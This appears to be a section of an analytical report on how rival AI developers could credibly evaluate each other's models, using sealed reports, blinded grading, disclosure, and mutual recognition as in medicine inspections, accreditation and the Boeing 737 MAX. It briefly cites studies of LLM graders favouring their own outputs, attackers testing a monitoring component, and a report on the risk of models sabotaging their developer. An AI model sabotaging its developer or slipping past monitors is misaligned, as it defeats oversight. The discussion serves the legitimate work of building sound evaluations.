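Airbnb used to post each review as soon as someone submitted it, so a guest who criticised a host could get a bad review in return, as on eBay. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) studies a change that Airbnb tried in May 2014. For a randomly chosen group, Airbnb hid both reviews until each side had written one. If only one side wrote a review, Airbnb posted it two weeks after the guest had left, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. Everyone else stayed under the old rule. The main sample covers stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June, and one analysis includes about 115,000 guests.

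Reviews became only slightly more critical. Among reviews by guests, the share with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. The sample was large enough that neither change was likely to be due to chance.

*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) gives more results from an earlier version of the study. Guests left 31% fewer one-star ratings, which Holtz and Fradkin attribute to less retaliation. Hosts wrote 10% more reviews and guests 2% more, apparently because people were curious to see the other side's review and had to submit their own first. Hiding the reviews led some people to write criticism they had been holding back and left others without a bad review to avenge. These effects partly cancel out in guests' average rating, which fell by only 0.25%.

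Airbnb extended the system to the whole site that July. But Fradkin and colleagues found that the franker reviews did not reduce adverse selection, where poor hosts get bookings because guests can't tell them from good ones.

Sealed reports might help AI developers more than they helped Airbnb's users, because a harsh report can hurt a developer far more than a bad review hurts a guest, which gives developers more reason to fear retaliation. They might also help less, because two developers that plan another round can retaliate then. The earlier calculation of when a developer gains by staying silent already assumed that A and B reported at the same moment, so sealing should protect a one-time exchange of evaluations well and regular exchanges much less.

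It also does not help when evaluators leave findings unreported. In another Airbnb experiment that Holtz and Fradkin describe, the company offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without reviewing their host. The coupon raised the number of reviews by 70% and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, so the silent guests had been less happy than the others. A developer that finds an awkward fault in its partner's model may likewise drop the whole test from its report. To prevent this, the companies would have to commit to a list of tests before seeing any results.

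### Sealed reports for two developers

Two developers could adapt Airbnb's system in four steps, with a government institute or another neutral party in the middle.

1. Before getting access, each company registers its tests with the neutral party, including the model versions, the number of runs, the scoring rules and the score that would count as a fault.
2. By an agreed date, each company deposits its full results and a draft report, and can't withdraw them.
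3. The neutral party opens both deposits together and publishes both reports on the same day. If one company misses the deadline, the other's report comes out anyway.
4. A public log lists every change made after the deposit, with the reason and the name of the company that asked for it.

The neutral party needs the reports themselves, though the companies might prefer to deposit only a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing one word in the file changes the hash, so A could publish the hash today and prove next month that it had not changed its report. But A could still read B's report and then keep its own private.

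The companies would probably need a gap between opening the reports and publishing them, so that each developer could point out mistakes and fix any dangerous fault before strangers read how to exploit it. Bargaining could start again in this gap, because each company would know what the other had written. The log would not stop them from trading favours, but it would record if two harsh passages were removed at about the same time.

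Anthropic already keeps such a log for some of its own reports. It published a risk report on 7 April and amended it on 10 April (Anthropic, 2026). One logged change clarified that attackers had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. Few readers would have noticed this material correction without the log.

Registration suits fixed sets of questions better than open-ended probing. A company that uses an automated investigator, as Anthropic did in 2025, can register the number of inquiries and their opening instructions, but not what the investigator will discover. It could report those discoveries separately as unplanned work, so that readers know the company was free to choose which ones to include.

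The company under test may also learn the findings early, because it can read the logs of any test run through its API. Anthropic, for example, could work out much of OpenAI's report before OpenAI wrote it. The contract would have to bar the people writing Anthropic's report on OpenAI from reading those logs. Security staff would still need the logs to catch distillation, and outsiders would have to trust Anthropic to keep the two teams separate.

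### Hiding who is testing

In a swap, each company knows who its tester is. In a pool, a central body could send all the test questions from its own account and publish the report without naming the developer that wrote it. The criticised company would then not know whom to punish, which would reduce *r*, the extra risk of receiving a harsh report in return.

With five developers, though, each has only four possible testers, and the tests themselves may identify which one it is. OpenAI's tests in 2025 included questions written to be difficult for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's relied heavily on agents built on Claude. An experienced engineer at Google could probably have told the two sets apart.

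Anonymity also makes it harder to disclose conflicts of interest. If xAI wrote a damning report on an OpenAI model, readers would want to know about Musk's quarrel with Altman. The central body could check for conflicts privately and tell readers that it had done so, but they would have to trust the check. It could instead name the tester a year later, but that would only postpone the retaliation.

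### Hiding whose model it is

If A's testers did not know whether a model came from B, C or D, they could not go easy on B in return for a mild report or punish it for a harsh one. But a model's answers tend to reveal who made it.

Sometimes the model says what it is. In one transcript that OpenAI published in 2025, Sonnet 4 responded to an attempted trick with "I'm Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic". Software could delete the name, but habits are harder to remove. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of OpenAI's questions about music, while OpenAI's own models nearly always tried to answer. If refusals were independent, the chance that Sonnet 4 would answer five such questions in a row would be 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000. A tester who got five answers in a row could therefore be fairly sure that the model was not Sonnet 4.

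A tester can also train software to recognise each company's style. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, did this with text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their software identified the right source 97.1% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between models lay in word choice, and it persisted after another model rewrote or translated the text. A central body therefore can't hide the source by paraphrasing the answers, and doing so could also remove the evidence that a safety tester is looking for. An unreleased model might be harder to identify, but any developer can collect thousands of answers from that model's predecessors.

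Even if such blinding worked, it would make the tests worse. The American and British institutes adapted their methods to o1, which testers can't do if they don't know which model they have.

Blinding the people who score the answers is more practical. One team would run the tests, knowing which model it had. A second team would receive shuffled transcripts from several models, with the names removed, and decide which answers were harmful. Some scorers would still correctly guess which model wrote an answer, but they would have fewer clues, particularly with short answers.

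Hiding the models' names from the staff who reviewed grading errors could have made OpenAI more convincing in 2025, when it blamed such errors for most of Claude's shortfall on StrongREJECT. OpenAI's report does not mention any attempt to do this. OpenAI was probably right, since the examples it published are persuasive, but a suspicious reader could call its explanation a favour to Anthropic.

### When another model does the scoring

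Most large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read, so a language model scores them. If that model belongs to one of the two companies, it may score answers from its own model family too highly.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) made this concern prominent with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked models to judge summaries of news articles and found that some recognised their own summaries more often than chance and also scored them higher. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), extra training strengthened both tendencies.

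However, a model's high score for its own answer may be deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing each score with a "gold" judgement, a more trusted estimate of how good the answer is. If a model gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and the gold judgement is 7, the measured bias is 1, regardless of how the model scored its competitors' answers.

More recent work suggests that the early studies exaggerated the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that some apparent self-preference was ordinary confusion. A grader that can't solve a problem will often pick a wrong answer, which may be its own. They repeated four well-known studies and compared the results with judgements in which the grader's own answer was not one of the choices. On average, this confusion accounted for 89.6% of the measured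 self-preference. Half of the repeated experiments no longer gave a statistically significant result, although some evidence of bias remained.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a clue by having models score one another's selections instead of text they had composed. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, they found no significant self-preference. But labelling a selection as the judge's own or another model's biased the scores. That is a good reason to strip names from transcripts before a model scores them, even if a determined investigator could still identify the source from the style.

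*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found favouritism that was harder to explain away. It persisted even when graders used a rubric, a list of specific criteria that ought to leave less room for taste. On a set of coding problems, the study's measure of favouritism, on which 1 means none, was 1.88 for answers that graders recognised as their own. Recognition may not be the cause, because a model may be more inclined to claim an answer it rates highly. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which models' guesses about authorship depended mainly on the quality of the answer.

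Much of this research concerns summaries, code and general questions, so it may not apply to judgements about whether an answer is dangerous. A grader can also be unfair to a rival's model without favouring its own family's writing. For example, deleting Claude's name would not have stopped OpenAI's grader from counting Claude's tactful refusals as failures.

The simplest remedy is to use several graders from different developers. If each of three graders misjudges 10% of transcripts and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be wrong about the same transcript only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote removes none. Real graders probably fall between these two cases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a liking for model-written text, though it detected no special preference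 for a model's own text, and graders with similar tastes will share some of their errors.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* shows how disagreement between two graders can help people choose which transcripts to read. Anthropic had used Claude to score how even-handedly several models, including Claude, discussed politics. It then had OpenAI's GPT-5 rescore a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. When staff read the answers, they found that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for neutral replies that didn't address the request.

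In a swap between Anthropic and OpenAI, a third company's model should ideally do some of the scoring, since neither side's grader is neutral. *Breaking the Mirror* tries to reduce a grader's self-preference by changing its internal activity. This requires white-box access, so normally only a commercial model's developer could apply the remedy, and readers would have to trust that it had.

### How disclosure can backfire

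Disclosure is much easier than blinding. A company states its interest in the result, and readers allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can leave people worse off.

In one experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from someone who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

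The researchers suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may feel that a warning entitles them to push harder, since the other person now knows what to expect. They may also exaggerate deliberately because they expect the other person to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, tested both explanations and found support for them. It also found that showing people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice helped.

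Later experiments have disagreed, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the dispute. Some researchers have found that the harm shrinks when advisers get feedback, risk punishment or have professional norms to follow. Cain and Banker reply that those experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Conflicts of interest in real professions are usually subtler, and the adviser may not even notice their effect.

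AI developers face feedback and possible punishment, because others can test a released model and embarrass an evaluator that missed or invented a fault. But their bias is likely to be subtle. An evaluator might, for example, move an awkward transcript from the summary to an appendix, and a disclosure at the top of the report would not help readers notice that.

Readers of a rival's report also have a harder task than the people estimating coins, who knew that their adviser wanted a high number. After a swap, OpenAI has reasons to be both lenient and harsh, so disclosing them doesn't tell readers whether to treat Claude as safer or more dangerous than the report suggests. Readers can sensibly only trust the report less, which would be unfair if OpenAI had reported honestly.

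Disclosure is more useful when it lets readers check the work. If OpenAI registers ten tests and reports eight, anyone can ask about the missing two without judging OpenAI's motives.

### What the 2025 reports disclosed

A published report on a rival's model should cover at least six matters. OpenAI's report on Claude dealt with about half of them.

| What to state | Why readers need it | OpenAI's report in 2025 |
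|---|---|---|
| That the evaluation was reciprocal, and when each side saw the other's findings | The fear of a harsh report in return depends on both | Stated the first in its opening sentence, but not the second |
| The access terms | A mild report may only mean that the tester had weak access | Mostly. It named the public API and said that some safeguards were relaxed, but not which |
| Who chose the tests | The company under test could steer the tester away from weak points | Yes. OpenAI used its own internal tests with few changes |
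| Who could edit, delay or veto the report | Readers need to know whose conclusions they are reading | No |
| Commercial ties and disputes | Either could make a report milder or harsher | No |
| Results left out, and why | A selection of honest results can still mislead | Partly. It explained why it had excluded tests that used developer messages, but not whether it had dropped any others |

Anthropic's report did about as well on the practical matters. According to the unofficial summary, Anthropic described the evaluation as mutual, said it had used its own internal assessments with some safeguards turned off, and listed ways its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic also explained why it left out OpenAI's o3-pro model. The summary doesn't mention editing rights or commercial ties, but it could easily have omitted them.

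OpenAI did not say whether Anthropic could edit OpenAI's findings before publication. This does not mean that Anthropic had a veto, but OpenAI could have clarified the arrangement in one sentence, for instance by saying that Anthropic could correct factual errors but not change or delay the conclusions, if that was the case. Readers have more reason to ask now than in 2025, because both companies have since sought considerable control over what outside evaluators publish.

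A careful disclosure of commercial ties would have mentioned that OpenAI had lost its ordinary access to Claude four weeks before it published, that it was by then selling GPT-5 in competition with Claude, and any plans for another round. OpenAI's lawyers might have objected to mentioning the lost access. But the dispute was already in the news, so the omission kept little from the public and gave sceptics something to criticise.

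The companies could also follow the 2011 finding and publish an outsider's view next to their own. Anthropic did something similar with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that the company's models would act against its wishes. It released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. If METR wrote a short review of each report in a swap, after seeing the registered tests and the full transcripts, readers would not have to guess how far to trust a competitor's report.

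## What happens when evaluators accept each other's findings

A government institute that receives OpenAI's report on Claude can use it as a lead for its own tests, or accept it without testing. Mutual recognition is an agreement between two bodies to accept each other's evaluations in place of their own. It reduces the number of checks a model goes through, whereas mutual evaluation, such as OpenAI testing Claude, increases it. Skipping the second evaluation saves time and money but may leave nobody to catch the first evaluator's mistakes.

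Regulators often assess each other's competence before they rely on each other's findings. For example, an American official might watch Spanish inspectors examine a factory and, if their work is good enough, stop visiting Spanish factories. Governments have long-standing agreements of this kind for medicines, laboratories and aircraft.

### Inspections of medicine factories

The United States and the European Union inspect the factories that make their medicines, and for years both sent inspectors to the same ones. In 1998 they agreed to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully carried out the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). A new version of the agreement took effect in November 2017.

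The EU had to assess only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which it approved in June 2017, while the FDA had to assess authorities in 28 countries. European officials were already auditing each other's inspectorates, and from 2014 the FDA sent experts to observe those audits (Abdoo, 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*). Each country then had to submit the audit report, four inspection reports, its inspectors' training files and a signed questionnaire about conflicts of interest. The FDA recognised the last of the 28, Slovakia, in July 2019, about five years after the first observed audits.

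Under the *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, published by the US trade representative's office, accepting a report means relying on its "factual findings". If American inspectors report that a factory's air filters failed, a European regulator accepts that finding but can still decide what to do about the factory's medicines.

Each side also kept several ways to check the other. It can refuse a single report that looks inconsistent, or suspend its recognition of a whole authority if it gives reasons. It can inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time if it gives written notice and lets the local authority join. European authorities must undergo an audit every five or six years, which the FDA may observe. If an authority goes six years without an audit, the FDA can carry out its own.

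The agreement has clearly saved work. Abdoo, an FDA official, reported that by December 2019 the agency had put off 157 inspections in Europe after reading its partners' reports. In the year to September 2025 it recognised 393 foreign inspections, 368 of them in the EU, according to FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. It still carried out 227 of its own in the EU, though that figure includes inspections of medical device makers, which the agreement doesn't cover. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* says the agency used a record 69 partner inspections that year to help it decide on drug applications.

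Nobody has shown whether medicines are as safe without the duplicate inspections. The National Academies' *To Improve Public Health, Medicine Regulators Worldwide Should Collaborate* found that most arrangements like this one do not call for any evaluation of their public health benefits. Abdoo agreed that the FDA needed more than counts of inspections.

The two sides have extended the agreement slowly. It has covered veterinary medicines only since 2023, and the FDA did not finish assessing the European authorities for these until May 2026. It still does not cover human vaccines. Since October 2025, after a pilot programme, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other parts of the world, case by case.

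### Accreditation bodies that evaluate each other

National accreditation bodies check that laboratories, such as one that tests toys for lead, make sound measurements. These bodies also evaluate each other, so that a country importing the toys can accept the laboratory's results without repeating the tests. Two international associations, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), ran the agreements behind this system until they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which began operating on 1 January 2026 (NATA, *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters*, 2026). More than 114,600 laboratories were accredited under ILAC's agreement in 2024 (ILAC, *Facts & Figures*). Regional groups still run the peer evaluations (IAF, 2026).

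The IAF/ILAC (2025) evaluation rules address many of the problems that arise when AI developers evaluate each other. A team drawn from several members evaluates each body at least every four years, preferably with no more than two evaluators from any one economy. Nobody who has worked for or advised the body in the past three years may join the team. The same person should not lead two consecutive evaluations of a body, and most of the team should be new each time. The evaluators read files and watch the body's assessors examine a laboratory. Other people then review the report, and a separate group of members decides whether to keep the body in the agreement, suspend it for up to six months, or expel it.

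These rules allow reciprocity. A Dutch evaluator can help assess the Italian body one year, and an Italian can join the team that assesses the Dutch body two years later. But the Italian would be one of several evaluators on a team that somebody else chose, so a bargain between the two countries would be hard to carry out.

One rule probably encourages leniency. Evaluators need positive feedback from the bodies they have evaluated to rise from trainee to full team member, and later to leader. Colleagues and a management committee also have a say, but an ambitious evaluator still has a reason not to upset anyone. Money is less of a problem. Under the rules of the Asia-Pacific regional group, APAC (2026), the body under evaluation pays the team's travel costs, but the evaluators donate their time.

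European law requires national authorities in the European Economic Area to accept reports from any laboratory accredited by a national body that is in the area and has signed the European agreement (European co-operation for Accreditation, *EA MLA report 2025*, 2026). The same law forbids national accreditation bodies from competing with each other, which removes the conflict of interest that is hardest to avoid among AI developers.

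### The Boeing 737 MAX

Europe and the United States have had an aviation safety agreement in force since 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home territory does most of the work of certifying a new aircraft. The other authority then validates the certificate, concentrating on features that are new, unusual or especially important to safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it later that month.

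The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software took its reading from one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, a US House committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. It had obtained notes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead regulators to demand more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an older system. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, and some of the FAA officials who most needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees.

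An international panel, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, had reached similar conclusions in October 2019. It found that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete system, and it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the agency.

EASA was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. European reviewers did examine other parts of the plane. Before they approved it, according to a 2019 Reuters report, they noted that pilots would have to turn a wheel by hand to adjust the trim in some conditions. But reviewers who concentrate on new features are unlikely to notice one that the manufacturer has chosen not to describe as new.

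The agreement did not stop Europe from acting. EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA. It then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, reviewed more of the flight controls than just MCAS, and flew its own tests. It let the plane return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA had. Its director, Patrick Ky, said EASA would also make more of its own safety assessments of other American aircraft. European regulators later questioned Boeing closely about the flight controls of its next large jet, the 777X.

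### Do these agreements discourage bad findings?

An evaluator that gives its partner a bad report may put the whole agreement at risk, along with the savings it brings. The medicines annex set deadlines for the FDA to finish assessing a certain number of European authorities. The dates on which the FDA recognised them, counting the United Kingdom, then an EU member, match those deadlines exactly.

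| Deadline | Assessments due | Authorities recognised since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 March 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 June 2018 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 December 2018 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 July 2019 | 8 | 8 |

The FDA recognised Slovakia four days before the final deadline. If it had received all the paperwork and still missed that date, the annex would have ended. The FDA could have met the deadline by rejecting Slovakia, but the EU could then have formally objected, and the annex would have lapsed about three months later if the two sides had not settled the matter. A rejection would also have delayed a valuable benefit, because European importers could stop retesting American medicines only once the FDA had recognised every country.

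The FDA may have lowered its standards to preserve the agreement. But the European authorities also knew years in advance what the FDA wanted, and had time to correct their faults before applying. The annex also let the strongest candidates go first. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have had to reassess a few of the authorities without knowing the FDA's verdict, as engineers re-measured the pollution in Gujarat.

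The accreditation figures are just as ambiguous. European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA MLA report 2023* (2024) lists 75 evaluations of accreditation bodies between 2019 and 2023 and one suspension. The 14 evaluations in 2023 produced 93 findings that a body had broken a rule, or between six and seven each. Evaluators also had time to look for faults, since the 17 evaluations in 2025 took 1,123 working days, or about 66 each, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *Infographics EA MLA report 2025* (2026). The bodies may have fixed their problems and deserved to stay in the agreement, or evaluators may record faults readily because the reports are confidential and the usual consequence is a plan to improve.

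Members do sometimes impose the heavier penalty. ILAC's *Signatory status of AERSSC, Nepal suspended* and *Signatory status of OGA, Guatemala suspended* record two cases from early 2023. In both, the regional group suspended the body first. Neither body belonged to a major trading country, and suspending the American or German body would disrupt far more trade. Two cases are too few to show that larger members get gentler treatment.

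The aviation agreement looks most like a swap. The FAA certifies Boeing's aircraft and EASA certifies Airbus's, so each authority needs the other to accept its home manufacturer's planes. EASA might have worried in 2017 that being harsher about the MAX would affect how the FAA treated the next Airbus. Investigators did not find that this happened. They blamed missing information and too much delegation, which would have caused trouble even if neither side had feared retaliation.

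On this evidence, evaluators still find faults under mutual recognition. It may have made them reluctant to act on the worst ones, but nobody seems to have tested that properly.

### Who accepts another's evaluation of an AI model

No developer, government institute or regulator appears to have a public agreement to accept another's model evaluations in place of its own. The 2025 exchange could not have replaced the companies' own testing before release, because the models were already on sale. Illinois will require each large developer to commission its own audit.

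The European Union's code of practice comes closest to letting AI developers accept each other's findings. A company can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a "reference model" that has already been through a full risk assessment. The reference model can belong to another developer, but only if the company has enough information about how that model works and what safeguards it has. A company usually has this information about its own older models but seldom about a rival's.

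In their joint work on o1, US AISI and UK AISI shared a period of access but ran separate tests and published separate results, so this was not mutual recognition either. Their findings suggest that neither should have relied on the other's results alone. In cybersecurity, they ranked o1 and the best comparison model in opposite order. US AISI used 40 public challenges, and its gap of ten percentage points came from four of them. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had written privately.

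They also differed on software and AI development. The American institute asked o1 to improve other AI models and scored it at 48%, against 49% for the best comparison model. The British institute gave it software engineering tasks, on which it scored 50% against 67%. Someone who read only one institute's figures would have thought o1 was level with its competitors at this kind of work, if they read the American ones, or well behind, if they read the British ones. Both may be right, since the tasks were different. The biology results can't be compared because the British institute did not publish its own.

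The international network of institutes ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The first was a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. In the second, nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. They found that the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of AI graders both varied between languages. The participants largely divided the languages among themselves, so the exercise could not measure how often two institutes would agree about the same test. The third covered AI agents, and its organisers said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, not the models' results.

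These exercises were useful, but they belong to the stage before mutual recognition. In accreditation, a well-established next step is proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and an organiser compares their results. APAC requires accredited laboratories to take part where practical. The AI institutes could do the same by testing identical copies of one model, perhaps with a planted fault.

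### What AI evaluators would need before relying on each other

The medicines agreement took five years of assessment, but a leading AI model may be out of date in months. An agreement on AI evaluations would therefore have to recognise the evaluator rather than each result, as the FDA recognises the Spanish inspectorate. If the British institute had shown that it tests models competently for cyberattack skills, the American one could accept its findings on new models without starting again.

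The institutes would first need common standards for what to test, how hard to try and how to report. The network's best-practice documents are a start, but they don't ensure that everyone searches thoroughly. In accreditation, teams from several countries observe the work in person. A team from Japan, Canada and France could similarly sit with the American institute while it tests a model, if the developer allowed it. This would be difficult for an unreleased model and impossible for a classified test.

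Institutes could also start by accepting only each other's facts, not their judgements, as under the medicines agreement. One institute could accept that a model solved 18 of 40 challenges under stated conditions and still decide for itself whether that was dangerous. This works best for fixed sets of questions. In open-ended probing, the important fact is often what the tester failed to find, which won't be in the report.

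A right to suspend would matter more in AI than in medicines, because an institute's competence could decline quickly if its best staff left for better-paid jobs. The institutes would also have to tell each other at once about a fault that appeared after release, as the annex requires for defective medicines.

None of this offers much support for mutual recognition between rival developers, because the FDA sells no medicines and European accreditation bodies are not allowed to compete. OpenAI could meet every technical condition and still have a commercial interest in what it reports about Claude. A regulator that accepted OpenAI's report without running its own tests would give up the check that makes a rival's evaluation reasonably safe to use.

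### Shared blind spots

If evaluators all rely on one tester's result, they all miss whatever that tester missed. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault. If five institutes test the model and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss the fault is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If four of them accept the fifth's result instead, the chance is 30%.

Five real institutes would not be fully independent, because they read the same research, use some of the same public tests and often grade answers with the same few models. Suppose that all five are certain to miss the same 10% of faults, and that each misses 30% in total, including that 10%. The chance that all five miss a fault is then about 10%. Relying on one institute instead of five would triple that risk, whereas it would multiply the risk by about a hundred if the institutes were fully independent.

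Evaluators lose the least by accepting each other's findings when their own tests would have been nearly identical. Common standards make it easier for institutes to rely on each other, but they also push evaluators towards the same methods and mistakes. The American and British results on o1 would have been easier to compare if both institutes had used only the 40 public challenges, but then neither would have tested o1 on the private British ones.

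Spot checks help with this only if they use different methods, and even then they catch only a small share of the missed faults. If a second institute re-tested one model in five and also missed 30% of faults, independently of the first, the overall chance of missing a fault would fall from 30% to about 26%. The greater benefit is that the checks show how many faults the first institute misses, so the others can stop relying on it if it misses too many. Before the crashes, European regulators had no such measure of how well the FAA was overseeing Boeing.
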